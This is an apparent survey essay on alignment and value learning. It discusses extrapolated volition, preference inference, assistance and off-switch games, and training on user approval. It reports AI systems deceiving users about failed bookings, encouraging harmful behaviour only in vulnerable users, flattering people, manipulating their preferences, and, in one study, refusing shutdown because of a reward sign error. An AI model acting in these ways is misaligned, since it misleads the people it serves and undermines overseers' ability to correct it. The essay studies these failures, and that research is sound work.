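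The proposal does not guarantee a kind result. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20% of people, when extrapolated, care about fairness. The other 80% might then vote to let anyone with a powerful computer create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to build in a list of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. He would allow the programmers only an off switch, possibly controlled by a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and either approves it or stops it.

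Even so, the programmers' values enter at the start, because the programmers have to decide what counts as knowing more or thinking better, whose wishes to extrapolate and what counts as agreement. A different procedure might lead to a different result that was also acceptable by its own standards. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He also says that the outcome would have no moral authority, and that he would refuse to help people get some things even if their extrapolated wishes agreed. He therefore presents the procedure as a fair way to begin, rather than defining good as whatever it produces.

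Yudkowsky warns people against using the same reasoning on each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too ready to interfere in each other's lives.

### Whose preferences count?

Anyone who adds up preferences has to decide whose preferences matter. Carlsmith feels some sympathy for a conscious Clippy who lies awake hoping for more paperclips. The sympathy fades when he imagines a system with no experience that just turns raw material into paperclips efficiently. Both have the same goal and pursue it equally well, so if preferences matter because they are preferences, consciousness shouldn't make a difference.

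Without a requirement of consciousness, the definition may include the preferences of too many things. One common view is that something has preferences if describing it that way helps predict what it does. Read loosely enough, this includes companies, viruses and thermostats. One might require consciousness because without it there is no point of view from which anything could go well or badly. That reason is plausible, but it depends on a view about what makes a being matter, which preferences alone don't settle.

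Whether AI systems count among the "others" could have large practical effects. Carlsmith imagines a machine that produces one AI after another, each with a randomly chosen goal, while a preference utilitarian struggles to rearrange the world to suit them all. If every such system counted, anyone able to build them could steer an agent trying to satisfy others' preferences, by building more systems that shared the builder's goal.

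Animals and infants raise a different difficulty, because it is unclear what idealising their preferences would mean. A hen wants to avoid pain, but nobody knows what she would want if she could reflect on her life, or whether she would still be a hen. Yudkowsky sees a similar problem with infants, because a six-month-old does not aim to become a human adult, and extrapolating its wishes alone might turn it into a very strange creature. He would extrapolate the wishes of the people alive today and let them decide how to treat infants and whether to include chimpanzees. Animals' interests would then count at first only as far as humans want them to.

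People who don't yet exist are even harder to account for. A hedonist deciding whether to create someone can ask how pleasant that person's life would be. Under a preference theory, a helper may be able to satisfy someone's preferences without ever creating her. Suppose Clippy would want as many paperclips as possible, and there is enough steel for 1,000. If building her would leave enough steel for only 700, she would prefer that the helper make the 1,000 and leave her unbuilt. But if the preferences of merely possible agents count, then Clippy's are only one set among infinitely many, and for every ranking of outcomes some possible agent has the reverse ranking.

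Counting only agents who come to exist avoids this, but the helper might then have reason to create Clippy against her own wishes. Filling the universe with tiny agents who want something trivial, such as for two plus two to equal four, might also seem good. If the helper instead only tries to avoid unsatisfied preferences, an empty universe would be better than a utopia in which one person gets a paper cut. Carlsmith hasn't found an attractive alternative.

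### Accepting some imposition

Faced with this dilemma, Carlsmith prefers to be Johnny Appleseed. He accepts that a helper's idea of what a good life includes shapes the help it offers, but he thinks helpers should not force that idea on anyone. A helper may put more effort into agents who want what it can offer than into those who don't, even though this makes it less impartial. He calls this his best guess and keeps some sympathy for the realist's hope of an objective answer.

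He would still help others largely on their own terms. If a boy wants an Xbox and his grandmother would rather give him a guide to wildflowers, she should lean strongly towards the Xbox. Agents with very different goals also have reasons to trade, keep agreements and live in peace, all of which require attention to what the others want. On Earth today, the conflict is often small, because nearly everyone wants helpers to cure diseases and prevent suffering.

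This seems the most defensible position, because it makes explicit a value judgement that the filters also need. But it gives up the main attraction of the original proposal, that a helper could leave every such judgement to the people it helps. It also offers no rule for how far the helper may follow its own view, which matters more if the helper is a powerful AI than if it is a grandmother.

### Do preferences capture what people value?

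All of these positions except hedonism and objective-list theories treat preferences as the basis of good. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this starting point in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the approach "preferentist" when it models people as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, treats expected utility as the standard of rationality, and directs AI systems to satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

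One objection to defining good as what others want is that a ranking of people's preferences leaves out the content of their values. People form preferences for reasons that involve "thick" concepts such as cruelty or courage, which describe an act and judge it at the same time. Two people may both prefer building a clinic to building a park, one out of concern for the sick and the other out of spite towards the children who would use the park. Their rankings are identical. Expected utility theory requires only that preferences be consistent, not that they be acceptable, so it treats both people as equally reasonable.

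Another objection is that some values have no common measure. Suppose a woman can't rank a career as a nurse against a career as a violinist. If the two had equal utility, raising the nurse's pay by £100 a year would make nursing the better choice. But she may find that the extra money doesn't help her decide. In that case no utility numbers can represent her view, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Her preferences violate completeness, the von Neumann-Morgenstern condition that a person can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think rationality requires completeness.

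They suggest representing such values with several numbers for each option, or with a range. An assistant could then treat one option as better only if it is at least as good on every scale and better on at least one. But this rule would often leave the assistant without a ranking to act on. For example, if the clinic is better for Ana's health and the park is better for her friendships, the rule favours neither.

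Harsanyi's work gives the best preferentist reply to both objections. He agrees that people value many things, including friendship, knowledge, achievement and control over their own lives. He calls these the objects of desires that most people share. Desires alone don't settle what to do when they conflict, but a preference shows which one a person gives priority. The philosopher Tim Scanlon held that people want friendship because it is good. Harsanyi replied that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who took no pleasure in company, even if they understood how useful friends could be. On this view, the reasons behind Ana's preference matter because they help to form it, and an assistant needs to know only the preference.

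With perfect measurement, this is a good answer to part of the first objection. A utility function over complete outcomes would cover both an ordinary clinic and one that turned away the poor, and the concerned voter and the spiteful one would probably rank the two clinics differently. But the function still wouldn't show that spite is a bad reason. Preferentists need a filter to exclude spite, which brings the usual problems with filters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected agree on standards for each role that an AI system fills.

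The reply is weaker against incommensurable values. Harsanyi assumes that a person has some order of priorities, at least after careful thought. The woman choosing a career may not have one yet, and might become a contented nurse or violinist depending on how she thinks it through. Yudkowsky would describe her volition as spread out, and he advises leaving options open in such cases. An assistant that picked a number for her would be making the decision itself. It can respect her wishes by keeping both careers available while she makes up her mind, unless a deadline forces a choice.

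## Can a person's utility be inferred from choices or reports?

A helper can learn a good deal about a person's utility from her choices and reports, but only if it assumes something about how she makes mistakes. Her behaviour alone can't confirm that assumption. To keep the problem simple, suppose that the helper serves only one person, Ana, that satisfying her preferences is the right aim, and that the helper doesn't influence what she wants or says.

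### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that maximises it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts from behaviour, assumes it is optimal, and looks for the reward function. The main difficulty is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One of them gives every outcome a reward of zero, which makes anything Ana does optimal. Ng and Russell choose a function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero function, but it is only a rule of thumb, because Ana may like her second choice almost as much as her first.

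Some of this ambiguity remains however much data the helper collects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it does harm only if the best action depends on which of the remaining candidate utility functions is correct. Suppose it rains half the time, and Ana always walks to work instead of taking the bus, though she has to decide before she knows the weather. If the bus is worth 0, walking might be worth 1.5 on dry days and 0.5 on wet ones, or 4 on dry days and −2 on wet ones. Walking averages 1 under either function, so both fit her choice. The difference is harmless if the helper knows no more about the weather than she does. If it can forecast rain, it should put her on the bus on wet days under the second function but not under the first.

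The helper could settle this by watching Ana on days when she has seen a forecast. In general, watching a perfectly rational person in enough different circumstances removes the ambiguity that matters, but people aren't perfectly rational.

### Rational, or anti-rational with the opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain a person's behaviour in two parts. The reward function R is what she wants, and the planner p is the rule that turns R into actions, including her mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

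Suppose Ana drinks tea from Monday to Thursday and coffee on Fridays. In fact she prefers tea every day, but on Fridays she is in a hurry and the coffee is nearer. Each of these explanations predicts exactly what she does:

| Planner | What Ana wants | What the helper should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best drink, or the nearest when in a hurry | Tea every day | Tea every day |
| Picks the worst drink, or the nearest when in a hurry | Coffee every day | Coffee every day |
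| Always picks the best drink | Tea, but coffee on Fridays | What she already drinks |
| Always picks the worst drink | Coffee, but tea on Fridays | The opposite of what she drinks |
| Follows this routine whatever she wants | Nothing in particular | Anything |

More observations won't help, because all five would still fit her behaviour even if the helper could predict everything Ana will ever do. Any reward function fits if the planner ignores it, as in the last row. A helper that can't exclude any reward function also can't be sure of avoiding a serious mistake. If each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to Ana, she can lose at most 2 from the wrong drink. Tossing a coin limits her expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

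When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second explanation is the first with both parts reversed, −p and −R, so its program is only a few symbols longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a mostly rational Ana who wants tea from an anti-rational Ana who wants coffee.

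The last three explanations are probably simpler than the true one. A program can construct each of them from a record of what Ana does, but the true explanation must also specify when she makes mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations like these three are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. The word "reasonable" is needed because someone could invent a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character.

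They argue but don't prove that the true explanation is more complex. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include many such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument. This part of the case is less certain, but the method fails even if it is wrong, because simplicity can't tell Ana's goals from their opposite.

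### What assumptions about error can achieve

People constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI system infer the rest from data.

Even the weak assumption that Ana usually picks what she prefers lets the helper dismiss both explanations in which she seeks out the worst drink. The evidence for this assumption is very good by ordinary standards, since people are usually pleased to get what they chose and complain when they don't. A sceptic could reply that anti-rational people would also complain about the wrong things, but the same doubt would undermine all of psychology.

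Stronger assumptions give more precise answers but are more likely to be wrong. Most systems assume mistakes are random, as in the Bradley-Terry rule. Under that rule with β = 1, choosing tea four days out of five means Ana values tea more than coffee by log 4, or about 1.39. But she chooses coffee on Fridays because she is in a hurry, not at random, so the estimate is too low. Years of further data would only make the helper more confident in it.

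Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several ways to model systematic mistakes. Developers can build in a list of known biases, but the list may omit an important one. They can have the system learn people's biases along with their preferences, but this brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unless they limit the possible biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume resource rationality, meaning that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. That assumption would favour the explanation that Ana grabs the nearest drink when she is in a hurry.

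Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful. Behaviour that looks irrational now might have been a good use of limited thought in the conditions humans evolved in, but they consider it extremely difficult to work out human goals from that. Doing so would also mean wrongly assuming that people want roughly what evolution favoured.

None of these assumptions settles whether an addict like Harsanyi's really wants to stop. If the helper's model counts his drug use as a mistake, the helper will infer that he wants to stop. Otherwise, it will infer that he wants to continue. The developers decide whether his drug use counts as a mistake when they choose the model.

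### What the person's values refer to

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a difficulty that would remain even if people were perfectly rational. People care about things they infer rather than observe, such as other people's happiness. Wentworth calls these latent variables, meaning quantities in a person's model of the world that her senses don't fully determine. A helper trying to satisfy her values has to work out what in the real world, or in its own model, corresponds to these variables.

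Ana cares whether the clinic's patients recover, not just whether she believes they have. If the helper shows her pictures of possible futures and asks her to rank them, it may learn only what makes a future look good to her. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows someone pictures from worlds with and without a hidden genocide. The person notices the genocide only when mass graves happen to appear in a news picture. The system therefore learns that the person dislikes news of genocide, and may come to rank unreported genocides above reported ones.

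Asking Ana to rank the helper's possible actions avoids the pictures but doesn't solve the problem, because she can't predict everything those actions would lead to. Some consequences may not fit into her model of the world. A person from centuries ago, for example, couldn't have judged genetic engineering because they had no concept of it. We also can't infer from Ana's choices how she values outcomes they can't affect. She may care whether a stranger on another continent is happy, yet never do anything that would show it.

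Wentworth presents this as a dilemma. If the helper uses Ana's model of the world, its plans will fail wherever she is mistaken. If it uses a better model, some things she cares about may not appear in it. She might want ghosts to be happy, and no correct model contains ghosts. Other concepts are easier to transfer. Trees occur all over the world, and examining one helps to predict others, so even an alien would probably have some concept of a tree.

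Current language models seem to capture what people mean by "tree" or "recovery" well enough to make the problem less severe than it may have looked in 2020. But a model that captures what Ana means by "recovery" won't necessarily pursue that outcome. If developers train it on people's judgements, it may learn to produce whatever looks like recovery, as the robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball. People often have to decide what to do about a value that rested on a false belief, such as a belief in ghosts, and the helper could follow Ana's own way of deciding. It would then rely on an idealised version of her preferences, which raises the difficulties that Harsanyi and Yudkowsky met.

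### Assistance games

The best-developed response to these problems is to keep the helper uncertain about what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward in every round, but it depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the person act.

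The robot tries to satisfy Ana's desires without adopting them as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her some. Ana also does better when the robot understands her, so she has a reason to teach it. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner would watch her make coffee efficiently, but if she wanted its help, she would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

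A small example shows how teaching a robot her preferences can be worth a sacrifice to a person. She wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She can make two items in any combination. The robot sees what she makes, then produces either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ = 0.49, she would get the most from her own turn by making two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude that she probably strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1 from her own turn, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed every choice simply showed what she liked best would expect her to do this only when θ was exactly 0.5.

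Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning which parts of a grid were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after demonstrations meant to teach it than after ones that just collected the most reward. The teaching worked best when the robot treated its teacher as fairly, but not perfectly, rational.

### Why uncertainty makes a helper defer

Uncertainty can also give a helper a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. Suppose the robot believes a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to Ana and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If Ana knows whether the plan is good and answers correctly, asking her has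 an expected value of 6, because she would approve the plan only if it was good.

The result changes if Ana makes mistakes. If she judges correctly with probability q, whether the plan is good or bad, asking is worth 10q − 4, which beats acting at once only if q is above 0.6. If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, q must be above 0.95. When a good plan would gain as much as a bad one would lose, as here, a robot that thinks the plan is probably good should ask only if Ana is more likely to be right than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

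*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows a person's orders with one that infers her preferences from those orders and does what it thinks best. If the second robot's model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as the first, and better if she sometimes gives bad orders. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

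### When the model of the person is wrong

These benefits depend on the robot's model of the person. Suppose it assumes that Ana cares only about how cheap and fast a train is. She orders a ticket for a slower, more expensive train because it is quieter. No weighting of price and speed can explain her order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and books the faster, cheaper one. Milli and colleagues found that robots obey less than they should when their models leave out something a person cares about, and obey more when their models include irrelevant extra features. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

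They also suggest a way to detect an omission. If a robot acts on the preferences that best explain a person's orders so far, and its model is sound, it should nearly always follow her first order, because almost any first order is right under some set of preferences. If the robot would often refuse first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient.

A more serious error is to get people's preferences backwards. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) studies a robot with a sign error in its reward model, so that it treats what people want as what they want to avoid. The robot may then refuse to shut down, and in some cases nothing the person does can prevent a loss. Checking whether the model predicts people's instructions could catch some errors, but not if the robot's model of the world is also faulty. The check would also fail if the robot's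 model of how people act on their preferences were reversed too, because the two reversals would cancel out and leave the predicted instructions unchanged.

Computation is another limit. Most earlier work on assistance games used around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tackles a Minecraft-like setting with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions quickly, but only for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows how a person and a robot that interact repeatedly can learn to get about 63% of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which computer scientists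 believe is false.

### Comparisons that Ana can't make

Ordinary assistance games assume that Ana has one utility function, so they can't represent values that are incommensurable for her, such as her health and her friendships. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that forcing her to choose between such values makes her look error-prone even if she is rational.

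They represent her values by two utility functions, one for health and one for friendships. When she chooses, she combines them with weights that vary slightly each time. Suppose she gives each function half the weight on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The clinic beats the park by 5 on health and loses by 3 on friendships, so its average advantage is 1. She would choose the clinic about 89% of the time and the park about 11%. If a second clinic beats the first by 1.5 on health and 0.5 on friendships, its average advantage is also 1, but she would choose it over the first every time because it is better on both.

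A helper that assumes a single utility function will treat her occasional choice of the park as a mistake. If it is also certain that the clinic is better, it has no reason to ask her, since it expects her to be wrong 11% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to someone it considers error-prone is never the best option for a helper with no uncertainty. They also simulated 1,000 people, each with a single utility function, who made 30 comparisons with random errors. A helper that used only its best estimate of their utility never deferred, while helpers that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

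Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't compare two options, and have the helper learn several utility functions for each person. If Ana is otherwise rational, no alternative to deferring to her is then better according to every one of her utility functions. This improves on the forced choices that RLHF generally uses. But a helper that is sure of her values and thinks she makes real mistakes will still prefer to act alone. A helper that forces her to choose but remains uncertain about her values may still ask her, so uncertainty seems to be a more important safeguard than letting her say that she can't compare.

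### Reports of happiness

Asking Ana how she feels gives the helper evidence that may be missing from her choices. Surveys often ask people to rate their happiness or life satisfaction from 0 to 10. These ratings measure something narrower than preference, and Ana may distort her answers if something depends on them. Even if she answers honestly, the helper can't be sure how much happiness or satisfaction each number represents.

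Suppose Ana tries two jobs. She rates every week of the first job 6. She rates half the weeks of the second job 3 and the other half 10, for an average of 6.5, so the second job looks better. But her ratings show only which weeks were better, not by how much. If going from 3 to 6 improves her life twice as much as going from 6 to 10, 3 could count as 0, 6 as 2 and 10 as 3. The first job would then average 2 and the second 1.5, which reverses the ranking of the jobs even though the order of the ratings is the same.

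The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made this objection to happiness research in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). They re-examined nine well-known areas of research that compare the average happiness of groups, and found that they could reverse the standard results by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. If the helper took the ratings as exact, it could trust a ranking to hold under every possible stretching only if one job had at least as large a share of weeks as the other at or above every score. Neither of Ana's jobs meets this condition, because the first has more weeks at 6 or above and the second has more at 10. Surveys that offer only a few answers make comparisons even less reliable, because people who give the same answer may feel quite different.

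In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied with evidence that people's ratings of their feelings predict what they do later. In surveys that followed the same people for many years in three countries, those who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their neighbourhoods, partners or jobs later, and the relationship was nearly linear.

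This shows that the ratings contain real information and makes extreme stretching harder to believe, but it doesn't prove that the steps are equal. Even if the step from 3 to 6 were twice as large as the step from 6 to 10, the relationship could still look straight if people's tendency to leave responded to true happiness in a way that cancelled the stretching. That would be a strange coincidence across several kinds of decision, so it is reasonable to start by treating the steps as roughly equal. A close result like Ana's 6.5 against 6 is still too fragile to act on. The helper could look at which changes in her ratings have led her to leave a job, but it would then be inferring her utility from her choices again.

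## What happens when the measurement can be influenced?

The methods for inferring Ana's utility assume that her wants and answers stay fixed while the helper studies them. But a helper whose score depends on Ana's approval can raise it by changing her instead of serving her. Ana can also distort her answers once she knows they steer the helper. In Garrabrant's terms, the helper's influence is a causal failure and Ana's distortion is an adversarial one.

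### Changing a report, a belief or a desire

Suppose the assistant has built the clinic and is scored by Ana's rating. It could flatter her until she gives a high rating out of politeness, which changes only her report. It could tell her falsely that the patients are recovering, which changes her belief. Or it could persuade her to stop caring about the patients, which changes her desire. Flattery and lies leave her utility function unchanged, and by that function the assistant has served her badly. Persuading her to stop caring changes the utility function itself, so by her new standards the assistant has done well.

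Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Who's in Charge?*, using the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first when her own values favour the forest, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

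Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for the risk that it would distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In about 50 cases, users had clearly adopted false beliefs that the assistant endorsed, and most still held them when the conversation ended. In about 50 others, users had sent personal messages that the assistant wrote, and many immediately regretted it. The study found no confirmed case of changed values, but its method detects harm only if the user recognises it during the same conversation, and a person whose values have shifted may never notice.

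Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these distortions. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward some of the conversations most likely to mislead people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI did train on such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

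OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable answers, and the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

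The new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong. The trial was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and a trial that counts their ratings will show an improvement.

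OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account shows how much of the change came from the ratings. OpenAI had altered several things at once, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

### What models learn from simulated approval

An experiment can isolate the effect of approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising. They used four settings:

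- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft.
- In travel bookings, the booking tool failed but users could not see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice on a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking, users who took the risk enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
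- In political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

Few real people would approve of a therapist who encouraged their addiction, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users who would. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find, because someone who checked 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

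Training often left scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. Adding ordinary safety data improved these scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather at the destination. The filter had become another proxy, and the model learned a behaviour that the filter missed.

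The study shows what a model can learn from approval, but not how often this happens, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad behaviour. They also note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who judge its answers, so it can't target the vulnerable ones.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what a model learns when it can't see what each user wants. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they were to blame for a conflict. Reddit readers had judged half of the writers to be at fault.

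Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate unchanged. The rate rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users. The model could still distinguish writers who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it told both groups more often that they were not in the wrong. Asking the model to say if they were wrong gave at-fault writers no measurable protection. The rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who did not.

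When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it behaved more like Williams and colleagues' model. It endorsed nearly all the users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with users who were at fault but didn't want validation. So training on approval can teach a model to flatter only the people who want flattery, if it can identify them, or to lower its standards for everyone if it can't. Lowering standards for everyone also harms people who would have preferred the truth.

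Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in five of six usable models that other developers had trained for empathy. When writers who were at fault asked for honesty, these five models endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. In the most extreme case, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. The comparison doesn't prove that the mix of users was responsible, because the developers also used different data and training methods.

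### How much do people reward agreement?

Simulated users reward agreement if researchers instruct them to. The evidence that real people do so is weaker than usually suggested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements. In one, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in another and only 1.5 in the third.

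Agreeing with a user is often right, and many of the gaps occurred where the user's claim was valid. When users made invalid moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a project that studies diverse values in five countries, slightly favoured disagreement. How much approval rewards flattery therefore depends on who is judging and what the developers ask them to judge.

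*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains that even a modest preference can have a large effect after optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer one point more than every correcting answer. Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by e^b, where b measures the optimisation pressure. The model would agree 54% of the time at b = 1 and 90% of the time at b = 3. If correcting answers had the one-point advantage instead, agreement would fall to 14% at b = 1.

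One experiment tested how often reward models favour sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Optimising for approval therefore strengthens whatever bias the reward model has on a given question, which isn't always a bias towards flattery.

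Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that agree with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 30%. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Other parts of a model's training also affect how sycophantic it is. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while greater scale and reasoning training increased resistance to it. Sycophancy can also arise after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

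People may be unable to correct for flattery when they rate a model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The flattery changed their beliefs about the conflict, and they then used those beliefs to rate the model.

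### When the person's preferences change

If an AI system changes what someone wants, "satisfy her preferences" no longer identifies a single goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier preference and her present one. It may also have caused the change, if it had learned that soothing her worries about her health pleased her more than encouraging her to eat well.

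In another of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. He now rates each showing at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. Suppose he rates a day without them at 0 in either state. If the assistant shows him the theories every day for ten days, the total is −1,000 by his current ratings and +1,000 by the ratings he would give as a believer.

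| Whose preferences count | Show nothing | Show theories for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob on each day | 0 | 800 |
| Bob at the end | 0 | 1,000 |

If the assistant judges each day by the preferences Bob has that day, it has a reason to convert him, because doing so loses 100 on the first day and gains 900 over the other nine. The criterion seems natural, since Bob is the one living through each day. Carroll and colleagues compare it to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time.

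Counting only Bob's final preferences fits the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but it gives the assistant even more freedom to manipulate him. Converting Bob would be worthwhile even if he had only one day left, because only the converted Bob's preferences would count. RLHF resembles this criterion, since people compare answers after reading them and the answers may have influenced their judgement.

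Serving Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but it would also entrench bad ones. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories, the assistant would keep showing them to him, and if he stopped believing them, it would try to convince him again. This criterion can also lead an assistant to change someone's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. An assistant that served his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

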